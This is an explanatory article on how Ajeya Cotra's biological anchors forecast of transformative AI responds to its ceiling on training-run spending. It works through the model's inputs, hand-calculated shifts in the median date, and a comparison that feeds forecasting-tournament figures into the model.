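# How sensitive the biological anchors forecast is to its ceiling on training-run spending

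## How does the biological anchors model turn spending into an arrival date?

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out in a draft report and Python model released in September 2020. She treats computing power as the bottleneck, so she estimates how much computation it would take to train a capable enough AI system, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points, and then works out the year when somebody could pay for it.

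Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, ranks the biological anchors forecast as the landmark AI timelines forecast of its period. It credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but finds that her headline date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. If the framework has held up better than the date, the error probably lies in the inputs. One input is a spending ceiling, which limits the cost of any single training run to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. How far that ceiling can shift the date depends on the rest of the calculation.

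In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so. Her model's arrival date is a proxy for that event. It is the year in which the computation to train one "transformative model" becomes affordable, meaning a single trained network that would bring about the acceleration if many copies of it worked across the economy. The calculation leaves out the further time needed to build the model, deploy it and wait for the economy to respond.

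Cotra told Filan that the proxy could give a date that is too late or too early. A collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written software, might transform the economy before anyone can afford to train the single large one. Or a developer might be able to afford the training run but lack suitable data and training environments.

### The calculation

What a developer can afford in a given year depends on how many dollars go into the largest training run and how much computation a dollar buys. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. So:

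affordable compute in year t = S(t) × H(t)

Here S(t) is the cost of the most expensive training run in year t, and H(t) is the number of FLOP per dollar. The default figures for 2025 are $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which give a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

On the other side of the comparison is the amount of compute that training would require. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra uses a probability distribution over it, the requirement distribution, which describes the FLOP needed with the algorithms of 2020. She builds it from six hypotheses, the "anchors", and gives each a weight. Better algorithms then lower the requirement year by year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is

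P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ ÷ Aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × H(t) ]

where wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, Rᵢ is the uncertain requirement under that anchor, and Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement by year t. For each anchor, one finds the share of the distribution that affordable compute already covers, multiplies it by the weight, and adds up the results.

Because these factors multiply, a tenfold increase in spending has the same effect as a tenfold fall in hardware prices or a tenfold cut in the compute requirement from better algorithms. A tenfold change takes 3.32 doublings or halvings, which is 6.6 years for spending that doubles every 2 years, 8.3 years for a hardware price that halves every 2.5 years, and 10 years for a requirement that halves every 3 years. Each trend also has a limit, and the spending ceiling is the limit on S(t).

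### What training would require

Most of the anchors start from an estimate of the brain's processing power. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith put this at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that a synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Cotra then assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She divides by ten because the model need not do everything a human can, and multiplies by 100 because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

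Three of the six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, apply what researchers know about training neural networks to a model of that size. Bigger networks need more training data, and the computation needed for each piece of data depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. This might be about a second for guessing the next word in a sentence, but it could be months or years for running a research project. The short-horizon anchor covers lengths from one second to about 17 minutes (10³ seconds), the medium-horizon anchor from there to about 12 days (10⁶ seconds), and the long-horizon anchor from there to about 32 years (10⁹ seconds). These lengths are in "subjective" seconds, which measure the time a human would take to take in the same data.

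In the short-horizon case, a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10³² FLOP of training goes through 10¹⁶ subjective seconds of experience, or about 300 million years. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of the method, estimates that training a model of this size on tasks that take days to months of thought would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021.

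The other three anchors start from biology more directly. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much compute as a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Multiplying the brain's processing power by that time gives only about 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because a very low figure would imply that systems that existed in 2020 had a good chance of being transformative. The evolution anchor assumes that training has to repeat all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra estimates this by supposing that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm. The genome anchor combines the processing power of the brain with a much smaller number of parameters (the adjustable values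 that training sets), one for each byte of the human genome, and assumes a horizon of years.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Most that better algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | factor of 100 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 20% | factor of 100 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | factor of 1,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | factor of 1,000 |
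| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | factor of 10,000 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | factor of 100,000 |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% | – |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives these medians in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its visual guide to the report. The guide gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%. The table reverses them to match the model's best-guess settings. The last row is Cotra's allowance for every anchor being far too low, which falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100 in the best-guess settings.

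The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told Filan. The model's probabilities climb slowly because affordable compute has to grow tenfold many times to cross a range that wide. Cotra regards the horizon length as the largest single source of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found her handling of it the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them thought the important tasks would turn out to need relatively little training compute.

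### The default inputs

The model compares the requirement distribution with a short list of numbers that describe 2025 and the changes from then until 2100. Cotra chose 2025 as the starting year because she expected spending to rise sharply between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards.

| Input | Default in 2020 |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years |
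| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ |
| Cost of the most expensive training run in 2025 | $1 billion (2020 dollars) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years at first |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |
| Improvement limit on algorithms | 2 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |

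If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, FLOP per dollar will take about 53 years to reach its maximum, in the late 2070s. Algorithms can reach their improvement limits much sooner. If the training requirement halves every three years, it reaches a hundredfold limit in 20 years. Cotra set low limits for the anchors with low requirements because training that already needs little compute should have less waste left for better algorithms to remove.

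Sources give different doubling times for spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with the predictions of a forecasting tournament, lists 2.5 years, but the passage it quotes from Cotra's report says "about two years", which is also Epoch AI's figure. Cotra derived her figure from a hundredfold rise over 15 years, which implies a doubling time of 2.26 years. Over those 15 years, spending would grow 181-fold with a doubling time of 2 years and 64-fold with one of 2.5 years. This difference is a factor of nearly three, or just under half an order of magnitude, which is small next to the uncertainty about the requirement.

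In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that accompanied the release, Cotra wrote that she had focused on the framework's structure and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

### Where the spending figures come from

Cotra's starting level of $1 billion for a single run by 2025 is an extrapolation. It required the cost of the largest run to double about every six months from 2020, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with what a company like Google could afford. She expected a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She thought excitement about deep learning was already strong enough for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that showed promising research results but earned little. She also counted unpublished runs, and guessed that the largest was already two to eight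 times the size of AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that had mastered the video game StarCraft II.

For the years up to 2040, Cotra instead estimated how much a company could raise if it had already spent $1 billion on a run and believed a transformative model was within reach. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would provide $100 billion to $500 billion on top of its cash. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She therefore estimated a project budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040.

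Only part of such a budget pays for the final training run. Cotra estimates that the whole project costs two to ten times as much as the compute for that run, once salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments are included. She settled on about $100 billion for the run itself in 2040, and growth to that figure from the $1 billion in 2025 gives the doubling time of about two years.

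Cotra based the ceiling on what the United States had been willing to spend on its largest technological projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. From these she assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the GDP of the largest country. As spending approaches that level, it takes longer to double, and it eventually grows only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year, roughly the American average of recent decades.

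One percent of American GDP was about $210 billion in 2020 and would be about $380 billion in 2040 at 3% growth. Cotra's $100 billion run is around a quarter of the 2040 figure, so on her schedule the saturation date, the year in which spending reaches the ceiling, falls after 2040.

The ceiling applies to one training run and doesn't limit what a company or the industry spends on AI in a year. A company that builds data centres, serves customers and trains several models at once could spend far more than 1% of GDP without any single run coming near the ceiling. The ceiling is also more generous than a comparison with its two precedents, Manhattan and Apollo, makes it look, because Cotra derived a limit for runs from the cost of whole projects. Under her ratio, a project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, so a run at the ceiling would belong to a project costing 2% to 10% of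 a year's GDP. The low end of that range lies between Manhattan and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo. This suggests that a strict reading of the precedents would have given a lower ceiling.

### The baseline forecast

A $100 billion training run in 2040 illustrates the calculation with Cotra's default inputs. By then the price of compute has halved six times since 2025, so a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the run uses 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If compute requirements halve every three years from 2025, better algorithms make the run equivalent to one with 32 times as much compute using 2020 algorithms, or about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. This figure comes from simple arithmetic on the default inputs, not from Cotra's Python notebook. It is far above the median of the lifetime anchor, just below the median for the short horizon, and about two and a half orders of magnitude below the median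 for the medium horizon, the anchor with the most weight.

The full model, run with Cotra's best-guess settings, gives these probabilities that transformative AI is affordable:

| By the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2036 | 18% |
| 2040 | about 26% (interpolated) |
| 2050 | about 46% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 come from Hadshar's comparison. Epoch AI gives the same figures except for 2050, where it has 47%. The 2036 figure comes from *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which cites the fourth part of Cotra's report. Published summaries of the model give no value for 2040, so the table's figure is a linear interpolation between 2036 and 2050, which rises two percentage points a year. The curve seems to keep rising at about that rate just after 2050, since it reaches 50% in 2052, so the interpolated figure is probably close,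 though it could be off by a few points.

Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* both put the 10th percentile of the arrival date at 2031 and the median at 2052. These figures are rounded enough that 2032 would do equally well for the 10th percentile. The 90th percentile is after 2100.

Cotra's own forecast was close to the model's output. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the exercise had left her with a probability of roughly 15% for transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which she later moved to 2040. She thought the model's curve was likely to be too high in the near term, because obstacles such as regulation can cause delays even when the compute is affordable. She also thought it was likely to be too low in the distant future, because by then researchers will probably have found routes to transformative AI that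 do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

These percentages account for less uncertainty than they appear to, because the requirement is a distribution but the growth inputs are single values. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years at first, and the ceiling is 1%. The 8% for 2030 is the probability that the requirement is low enough, given that prices, algorithms and spending follow their assumed paths. Anyone who doubts one of those paths has to change the input and rerun the model. Cotra did this with conservative and aggressive settings. The probability by 2036 was 18% in the baseline, 2% with the conservative settings and 45% with the aggressive ones.

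## Which arrival dates can the spending ceiling move?

Rerunning Cotra's notebook would show how a different ceiling changes the forecast, but the effect can also be worked out by hand. The hand calculation is short because spending, hardware and algorithms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in doublings per year. This simplified version of the model, called the reconstruction here, takes Cotra's default inputs and her median of 2052 as given and calculates only how far a new ceiling shifts the dates. Its results are all hand arithmetic, not output from her notebook.

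### Counting in doublings

| Quantity | Time to double (or halve) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, below the ceiling | 2 years | 0.50 |
| Spending on the largest run, at the ceiling | 23 years | 0.043 |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 0.40 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 3 years | 0.33 |
| Effective compute, below the ceiling | 10 months | 1.23 |
| Effective compute, at the ceiling | 15 months | 0.78 |

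Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so its growth rate in doublings a year is the sum of the rates for spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows with GDP at 3% a year, or 0.043 doublings a year.

The three-year halving time for algorithms replaces Cotra's separate figures for each anchor. A reader's review under *Draft report on AI timelines* summarises her assumption as about one order of magnitude a decade, which is equivalent to a halving every three years.

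As the last two rows show, reaching the ceiling cuts the growth of effective compute by a little over a third, from 1.23 doublings a year to 0.78. Hardware and algorithms keep improving as before, so the largest affordable run keeps getting more powerful even after spending on it stops rising as a share of GDP.

### When the ceiling starts to bind

The reconstruction puts the GDP of the United States at $25 trillion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. One percent of that is $250 billion, or 250 times the $1 billion that the model assumes for the largest run in 2025. A factor of 250 is 7.97 doublings. Spending gains on the ceiling by 0.5 − 0.043 = 0.457 doublings a year, because the ceiling rises with GDP while spending chases it. So:

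years from 2025 to saturation = 7.97 ÷ 0.457 = 17.4

The saturation date is therefore about 2042, when the largest run costs about $420 billion. Before that year the ceiling does not affect the calculation, provided that spending doubles exactly every two years until it hits the limit.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 0.004% |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 0.02% |
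| 2036 | $45 billion | 0.13% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 0.46% |
| 2042 | $420 billion | 1% |

A ceiling can change the probability for a given year only if it is lower than the share in that year's row. Any ceiling above 0.02% of GDP leaves the 2030 probability unchanged, and any ceiling above about 0.5% leaves the 2040 probability unchanged, so raising the ceiling from 1% to 3%, 10% or 100% affects neither. This holds however much compute transformative AI needs, because the higher ceiling doesn't change how much compute is affordable in those years. For example, putting all the weight on the short-horizon anchor gives a much higher probability for 2040, but raising the ceiling from 1% still doesn't change it.

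The year 2036 has its own row because it bears on the decisions Cotra wanted the model to inform. She told Filan that what mattered most for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether one could plausibly argue that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within the next 10 to 20 years. Her report cites a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, her colleague there, that put the chance at 10% or more by 2036. On the original schedule, spending in 2036 is only about an eighth of the way to the ceiling, so setting the ceiling at 1% instead of 3% doesn't affect the answer to the question that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

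### How far the median moves

The median is different because 2052 comes almost ten years after saturation. Effective compute grows by 21.5 doublings between 2025 and the saturation date (17.4 years at 1.23 a year) and by another 7.4 from then until 2052 (9.6 years at 0.78), for a total of 28.9. The reconstruction uses this total as the growth needed for the model's probability to reach 50%, and keeps it fixed while the ceiling changes.

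Of the 28.9 doublings, hardware supplies 10.8, algorithms 9.0 and spending 9.1. Together they raise compute from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 to about 2 × 10³⁵ in 2052. The 2052 figure is about seven times the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor, roughly where one would expect the middle of the combined distribution to fall given Cotra's weights on the anchors. It also fits Astral Codex Ten's description of the full increase as twelve orders of magnitude, if the starting point is the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

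As long as spending reaches the ceiling before the median date, the path by which it got there drops out, and the median depends only on the level of the ceiling:

years from 2025 to the median = (28.9 − log₂(C ÷ $1 billion)) ÷ 0.776

where C is the ceiling in dollars in 2025. With C at $250 billion the logarithm is 7.97 and the answer is 27 years, as it should be. Multiplying C by ten adds 3.32 to the logarithm and takes 3.32 ÷ 0.776 = 4.3 years off the date. A tenfold cut adds 4.3 years, and a change by a factor of three is worth about two.

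| Ceiling (share of GDP) | Level in 2025 | Saturation date | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $25 billion | 2035 | 2056 |
| 0.3% | $75 billion | 2039 | 2054 |
| 1% (default) | $250 billion | 2042 | 2052 |
| 3% | $750 billion | 2046 | 2050 |
| 10% | $2.5 trillion | 2050 | 2048 |
| None | – | never | 2048 |

A hundredfold difference between the ceilings in the table moves the median by eight years. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 10% gains slightly less than the full 4.3 years because spending would not reach 10% before the median date. With no ceiling, effective compute doubles 1.23 times a year and completes the 28.9 doublings after 23.4 years, in the middle of 2048. By then the largest run costs $3.4 trillion in an economy of $50 trillion, or just under 7% of GDP. Raising the ceiling above that level therefore can't bring the median forward any further on this schedule.

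The case without a ceiling is useful as a bound, even for readers who don't believe in a $3.4 trillion training run. By Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost, a run at 7% of GDP would belong to a project that cost between 14% and 70% of a year's output. Even someone who thought the 1% ceiling far too strict, and was willing to consider spending on the scale of a world war, could bring the median forward by at most three and a half years by raising the ceiling.

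Lowering the ceiling has no such bound, so a critic who finds 1% too generous can keep pushing the median back by choosing a lower figure. The formula probably understates the delay. The medium-horizon anchor limits algorithmic improvement to a factor of a thousand, which a halving of required compute every three years would reach by about 2055. After that, further progress for this anchor comes only from hardware and GDP growth. Taking the limit into account would move the median for a 0.1% ceiling from 2056 to about 2057.

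### What the 4.3 years depend on

How far a tenfold change in the ceiling moves the arrival date depends on how fast everything else progresses after spending reaches the ceiling. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 years, the lower end of Cotra's range, the date moves by 3.5 years. If halving takes 3.5 years, the upper end, the date moves by 4.6 years. If the price of compute took 5 years to halve after 2042 instead of 2.5, the date would move by 5.8 years. Faster progress elsewhere makes the ceiling less important because a developer who cannot spend ten times more waits less time until the same money buys ten times as much.

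The formula's reliance on the hardware trend is a weak spot, because it uses the trend in the years for which Cotra trusted it least. Hadshar quotes her saying that the price forecast felt most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. A slowdown in hardware progress in the 2040s would itself make the median date later, and it would also make the ceiling matter more.

Between about 2055 and 2078, well beyond the median date, algorithms for the medium-horizon anchor are at their limit. Effective compute for that anchor grows by only 0.44 doublings a year, so raising the ceiling tenfold brings arrival forward by 7.5 years. FLOP per dollar also reaches its maximum in 2078. After that, only GDP growth increases the anchor's effective compute, and it would take 78 years to match a tenfold increase in the ceiling.

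These long delays change the probabilities less than one might expect. The model's probability rises by about 28 percentage points between 2052 and 2100, while effective compute grows by four to six orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Raising the ceiling tenfold would allow one more order of magnitude, and so add something like five points by 2100. That is a rough average, and it concerns the part of the forecast that got the least attention. Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues were mostly trying to get the early tail right. When Filan asked whether the largest runs might take decades to carry out even once somebody could pay for them, she said that this could stretch the late tail, so she hadn't gone deeply into it.

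### Reading off probabilities

To get the probability for a particular year, one can convert a change in compute into years and then look up the baseline forecast at the shifted date. Take a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP and the year 2040:

1. On the default schedule the largest run in 2040 costs $181 billion.
2. With the lower ceiling it costs 0.1% of that year's GDP, which is $39 billion.
3. The difference is a factor of 4.6, or 2.2 doublings.
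4. Effective compute grows by 1.23 doublings a year at that point in the baseline, so 2.2 doublings amount to 1.8 years.
5. A developer in 2040 can therefore afford what the baseline allows in early 2038, and the probability is the baseline's value for that date.

The baseline probability rises by two percentage points a year, so a 1.8-year delay lowers the probability of arrival by 2040 by nearly 4 points, from 26% to about 22%. The probability by 2030 doesn't change, because spending does not reach even this low ceiling until 2035.

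| Ceiling | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 17–18% | 22% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 8% | 18% | 25% | 42% |
| 1% (default) | 8% | 18% | 26% | 46% |
| 3% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 50% |
| 10% or none | 8% | 18% | 26% | about 54% |

The default row repeats the baseline forecast, and the other rows come from the reconstruction. The 54% is the least certain entry because it depends on the curve rising by two points a year until 2054, and the curve may well flatten a little sooner.

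For 2050 the conversion uses the slower growth rate of 0.78 doublings a year, which is why the effects are so much larger than in 2040. A tenfold cut in the ceiling lowers the 2050 probability by about 9 percentage points, and removing the ceiling raises it by about 8. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings.

If the largest training run stayed at $1 billion for good, effective compute in 2036 would be 5.5 doublings below the baseline, a lag of four and a half years. The probability for 2036 would then equal the baseline's value for the middle of 2031, which is about 10%, the same as Karnofsky's figure from 2016. Eleven years of cheaper hardware and better algorithms would be enough to bring the model's probability to that level without any increase in spending.

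This method introduces a small error because Cotra's allowance for every anchor being too low shrinks over time, whatever happens to compute. Looking up an earlier or later date on the curve therefore uses a slightly different allowance. For a shift of four years, the error is well under half a percentage point.

A larger uncertainty is in the baseline curve itself, mainly its early years. Cotra told Filan that she had lowered the weight on the possibility that transformative AI was already cheap to train, because somebody would have done it. She thought it very unlikely that a transformative model could cost $1 million without anyone having trained one, but at $30 billion she had no strong view either way. When she gave all six anchors equal weight, the median and the probability within 30 years hardly changed, but the probabilities within 5 and 10 years changed considerably. She said she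 had most confidence in the median. The 8% for 2030 could therefore easily be wrong, but the probability for that year would still be insensitive to the ceiling.

### If spending slows before it reaches the ceiling

The claim that a higher ceiling adds nothing by 2040 assumes that spending doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling and then slows abruptly. Published descriptions of the model differ on this. Epoch AI describes a doubling time of 2 years and a ceiling of 1% of GDP, which suggests an abrupt slowdown. Hadshar writes that the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the ceiling, and the name of the input in Cotra's model, the doubling time "at start of period", also suggests a gradual slowdown. Neither account gives an equation for the slowdown.

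If spending bends, the ceiling holds it back for years before saturation, and lifting the ceiling would raise the 2040 probability after all. A logistic curve is a natural way to estimate by how much. It starts out as exponential growth and slows in proportion to how much of the available room is already used up:

spending as a share of the ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 + 249 × 2^(−0.457t))

where t is the number of years since 2025. The constant 249 makes the share 1/250 at the start, and 0.457 is the rate at which spending gains on the ceiling.

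On the logistic path, the largest run costs $5.6 billion in 2030, compared with $5.7 billion with a sudden stop. In 2036 it costs $40 billion instead of $45 billion. The gap widens by 2040, when the largest run costs $124 billion on the logistic path and $181 billion with a sudden stop. In 2042, when the original version reaches the ceiling, spending on the logistic path is only half the ceiling.

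Removing the ceiling would therefore increase spending in 2040 by a factor of 1.46, or 0.55 doublings. That is equivalent to about half a year, and it raises the probability of arrival by 2040 by about 1 percentage point. The increase is about a third of a point by 2036 and negligible by 2030.

There is some reason to think the curve bends, because the logistic path comes much closer than strict doubling to Cotra's $100 billion run in 2040. Her figure also allows a guess at how large the effect could be. If the ceiling alone explained the whole difference between $181 billion and $100 billion, removing it would add 0.86 doublings, which would add about a point and a half by 2040.

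The shape of the spending curve barely affects the median. By 2052 the logistic path has reached 95% of the ceiling, so the distance to the median is almost the same as before, and removing the ceiling still brings the date forward to 2048. The only visible change is with a ceiling of 10%, where spending now starts to slow in the 2040s and the median is 2049.

Raising the ceiling has even less effect if spending grows more slowly. With Hadshar's doubling time of 2.5 years, which Cotra accepted when she reviewed the comparison, spending takes until 2047 to reach 1% of GDP. The median arrival date with the default ceiling is still 2052, but removing the ceiling moves it only a year and a half earlier, because spending is below the ceiling for most of that time.

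## What happened when other forecasters' spending figures were put into the model?

In Cotra's model, the cost of the largest training run doubles about every two years until it nears the ceiling. The main published test of her spending inputs used a doubling time of 8.4 years. The test's figures came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other risks. Some of the tournament's questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, so the institute and Rose Hadshar put the answers into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

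The participants argued in teams for four months before settling on their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much. The cost of the largest training run was something of an exception, as the experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them during the discussion.

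### The design of the test

Three questions mattered, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. The first was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The second was the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power at the same dates. The third was how much less compute would be needed by 2024 and 2030 to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012.

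The model needs a starting level and a growth rate for each quantity. Hadshar took the starting levels for spending and hardware from the median forecasts for 2024. She inferred the growth rates from the first and last forecasts, which run to 2050 for spending and hardware but only to 2030 for algorithms. She kept Cotra's values for everything the tournament's questions did not cover, including the requirement distribution, the improvement limits and the 1% ceiling.

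The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run was $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030, and a doubling time of 8.4 years implies roughly $300 million for 2050. They therefore expected the cost to take about four years to double before 2030 and more than twelve years afterward. Using a single growth rate leaves out this slowdown and gives a cost of only about $53 million for 2030. This makes the early probabilities slightly too low, though the gap in spending is less than one doubling.

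Hadshar also ran an aggressive version using the group's 5th percentile for hardware cost and its 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress. She reversed these percentiles for a conservative version.

| | Cotra (2020) | Tournament median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that cost (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
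| Starting FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of compute (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Halving time of compute requirements (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median arrival date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

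The table keeps Hadshar's figure of 2.5 years, rather than two, for Cotra's spending doubling time. Hadshar treats the model's input, a point estimate for the start of the period, as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. The choice doesn't affect the tournament columns because they replace this figure.

Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative versions as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. The true interval is probably narrower, because each version assumes that all three forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Even so, the superforecasters' aggressive inputs give lower probabilities than Cotra's at every date. Only the experts' aggressive inputs, which give 51% by 2050, produce a higher probability than hers.

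The date of 2090 is approximate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar (2023) published three days before the comparison, gave the median as about 2080 and the probability by 2100 as 61%. The 2090 date fits the published probabilities better, because a straight line from about 35% by 2070 to about 60% by 2100 crosses 50% in 2088.

These results are not the forecasters' own predictions of when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar thinks they are unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. In a survey after the tournament, which defined transformative AI as causing a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by 15%, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, about a tenth of what the model produced from their inputs. Hadshar also warns that none of the questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly and that the results depend heavily on the requirement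 distribution. If transformative AI needs far less compute than Cotra thought, it could arrive very early even with the tournament's spending figures.

### A schedule that never reaches the ceiling

Hadshar calls the doubling time of spending "the single biggest driver of difference" among the inputs for which the tournament had forecasts. The spending ceiling played no part in this result, because spending that grows at the tournament's median rate never reaches it. At that rate, the largest run costs about $17 billion in 2100. With the reconstruction's figure for GDP, 1% of the American economy would be $2.3 trillion that year, roughly 135 times as much. Even a ceiling of 0.01% would not be reached by 2100.

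The other versions don't reach the ceiling either. On the aggressive schedule, the largest run costs about $160 billion in 2100, or 7% of that year's ceiling. On the conservative schedule, it costs about $1 billion in 2100, the level Cotra expected for 2025.

The test therefore measures how much the path of spending matters when developers never come near the ceiling, a case the reconstruction leaves out when it varies only the ceiling. Removing the ceiling from Cotra's schedule moves the median by at most three and a half years, because spending still has to climb at the assumed rate. A much slower climb can delay the median by far more than that.

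### How much of the delay comes from spending

Hadshar changed the inputs together, but the reconstruction can separate them. Take the spending figures alone and leave hardware and algorithms at Cotra's defaults. Starting at $35 million instead of $1 billion puts developers 4.8 doublings behind in 2025, so effective compute has to grow by 33.7 doublings instead of 28.9 before the probability reaches 50%. It also grows more slowly:

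0.12 (spending) + 0.40 (hardware) + 0.33 (algorithms) = 0.85 doublings a year

Dividing 33.7 by 0.85 gives just under 40 years, which puts the median at about 2065. The table shows this result and the results of three other changes. All these figures come from the reconstruction's arithmetic, which leaves out the improvement limits.

| Tournament figure used | Median arrival date | Delay | Probability by 2040 |
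|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cotra's defaults) | 2052 | – | 26% |
| Starting cost of the largest run only | 2052 | under 1 year | 18% |
| Doubling time of spending only | 2059 | 7 years | 17% |
| Both spending figures | 2065 | 13 years | 10% |
| Halving time of the price of compute only | 2059 | 7 years | 22% |

Lowering the starting cost alone barely changes the median. If spending doubles every two years, it gets close to the ceiling by 2052 even from $35 million per run in 2025, and a low start makes little difference once the ceiling is the limit. The low start matters a lot for the 2040 forecast, because spending has not caught up by then. If spending doubles only every 8.4 years, it never catches up, so the low start adds almost six years to the delay from slow growth.

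Slower declines in hardware prices delay the median as much as slower spending growth does, but they lower the probability of transformative AI by 2040 by only 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for the spending growth rate and 16 for the two spending figures together. The effect by 2040 is smaller because a change in a growth rate takes time to build up, and because the halving time for hardware prices rises only from 2.5 to 4.1 years, while the doubling time for spending rises from 2 to 8.4 years.

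### Why the full test gives 2090

Delays of 13 and 7 years do not explain the 2090 date, and the tournament's forecast had algorithms improving faster than Cotra's did, which should have made the date earlier. Putting all the tournament's figures into the reconstruction and ignoring the improvement limits gives a median of about 2058.

The limits explain most of the difference. If the requirement halves every 1.6 years, algorithms reach the medium-horizon anchor's thousandfold limit in about 2041. After that, effective compute grows only through hardware and spending, which add 0.36 doublings a year on the tournament's figures, less than half the rate in Cotra's model after saturation. Applying this limit moves the reconstruction's median from 2058 to about 2088, close to Hadshar's result. Such a close match wouldn't be expected from so simple a method, since the other anchors have different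 limits, but it does suggest that the mechanism is right.

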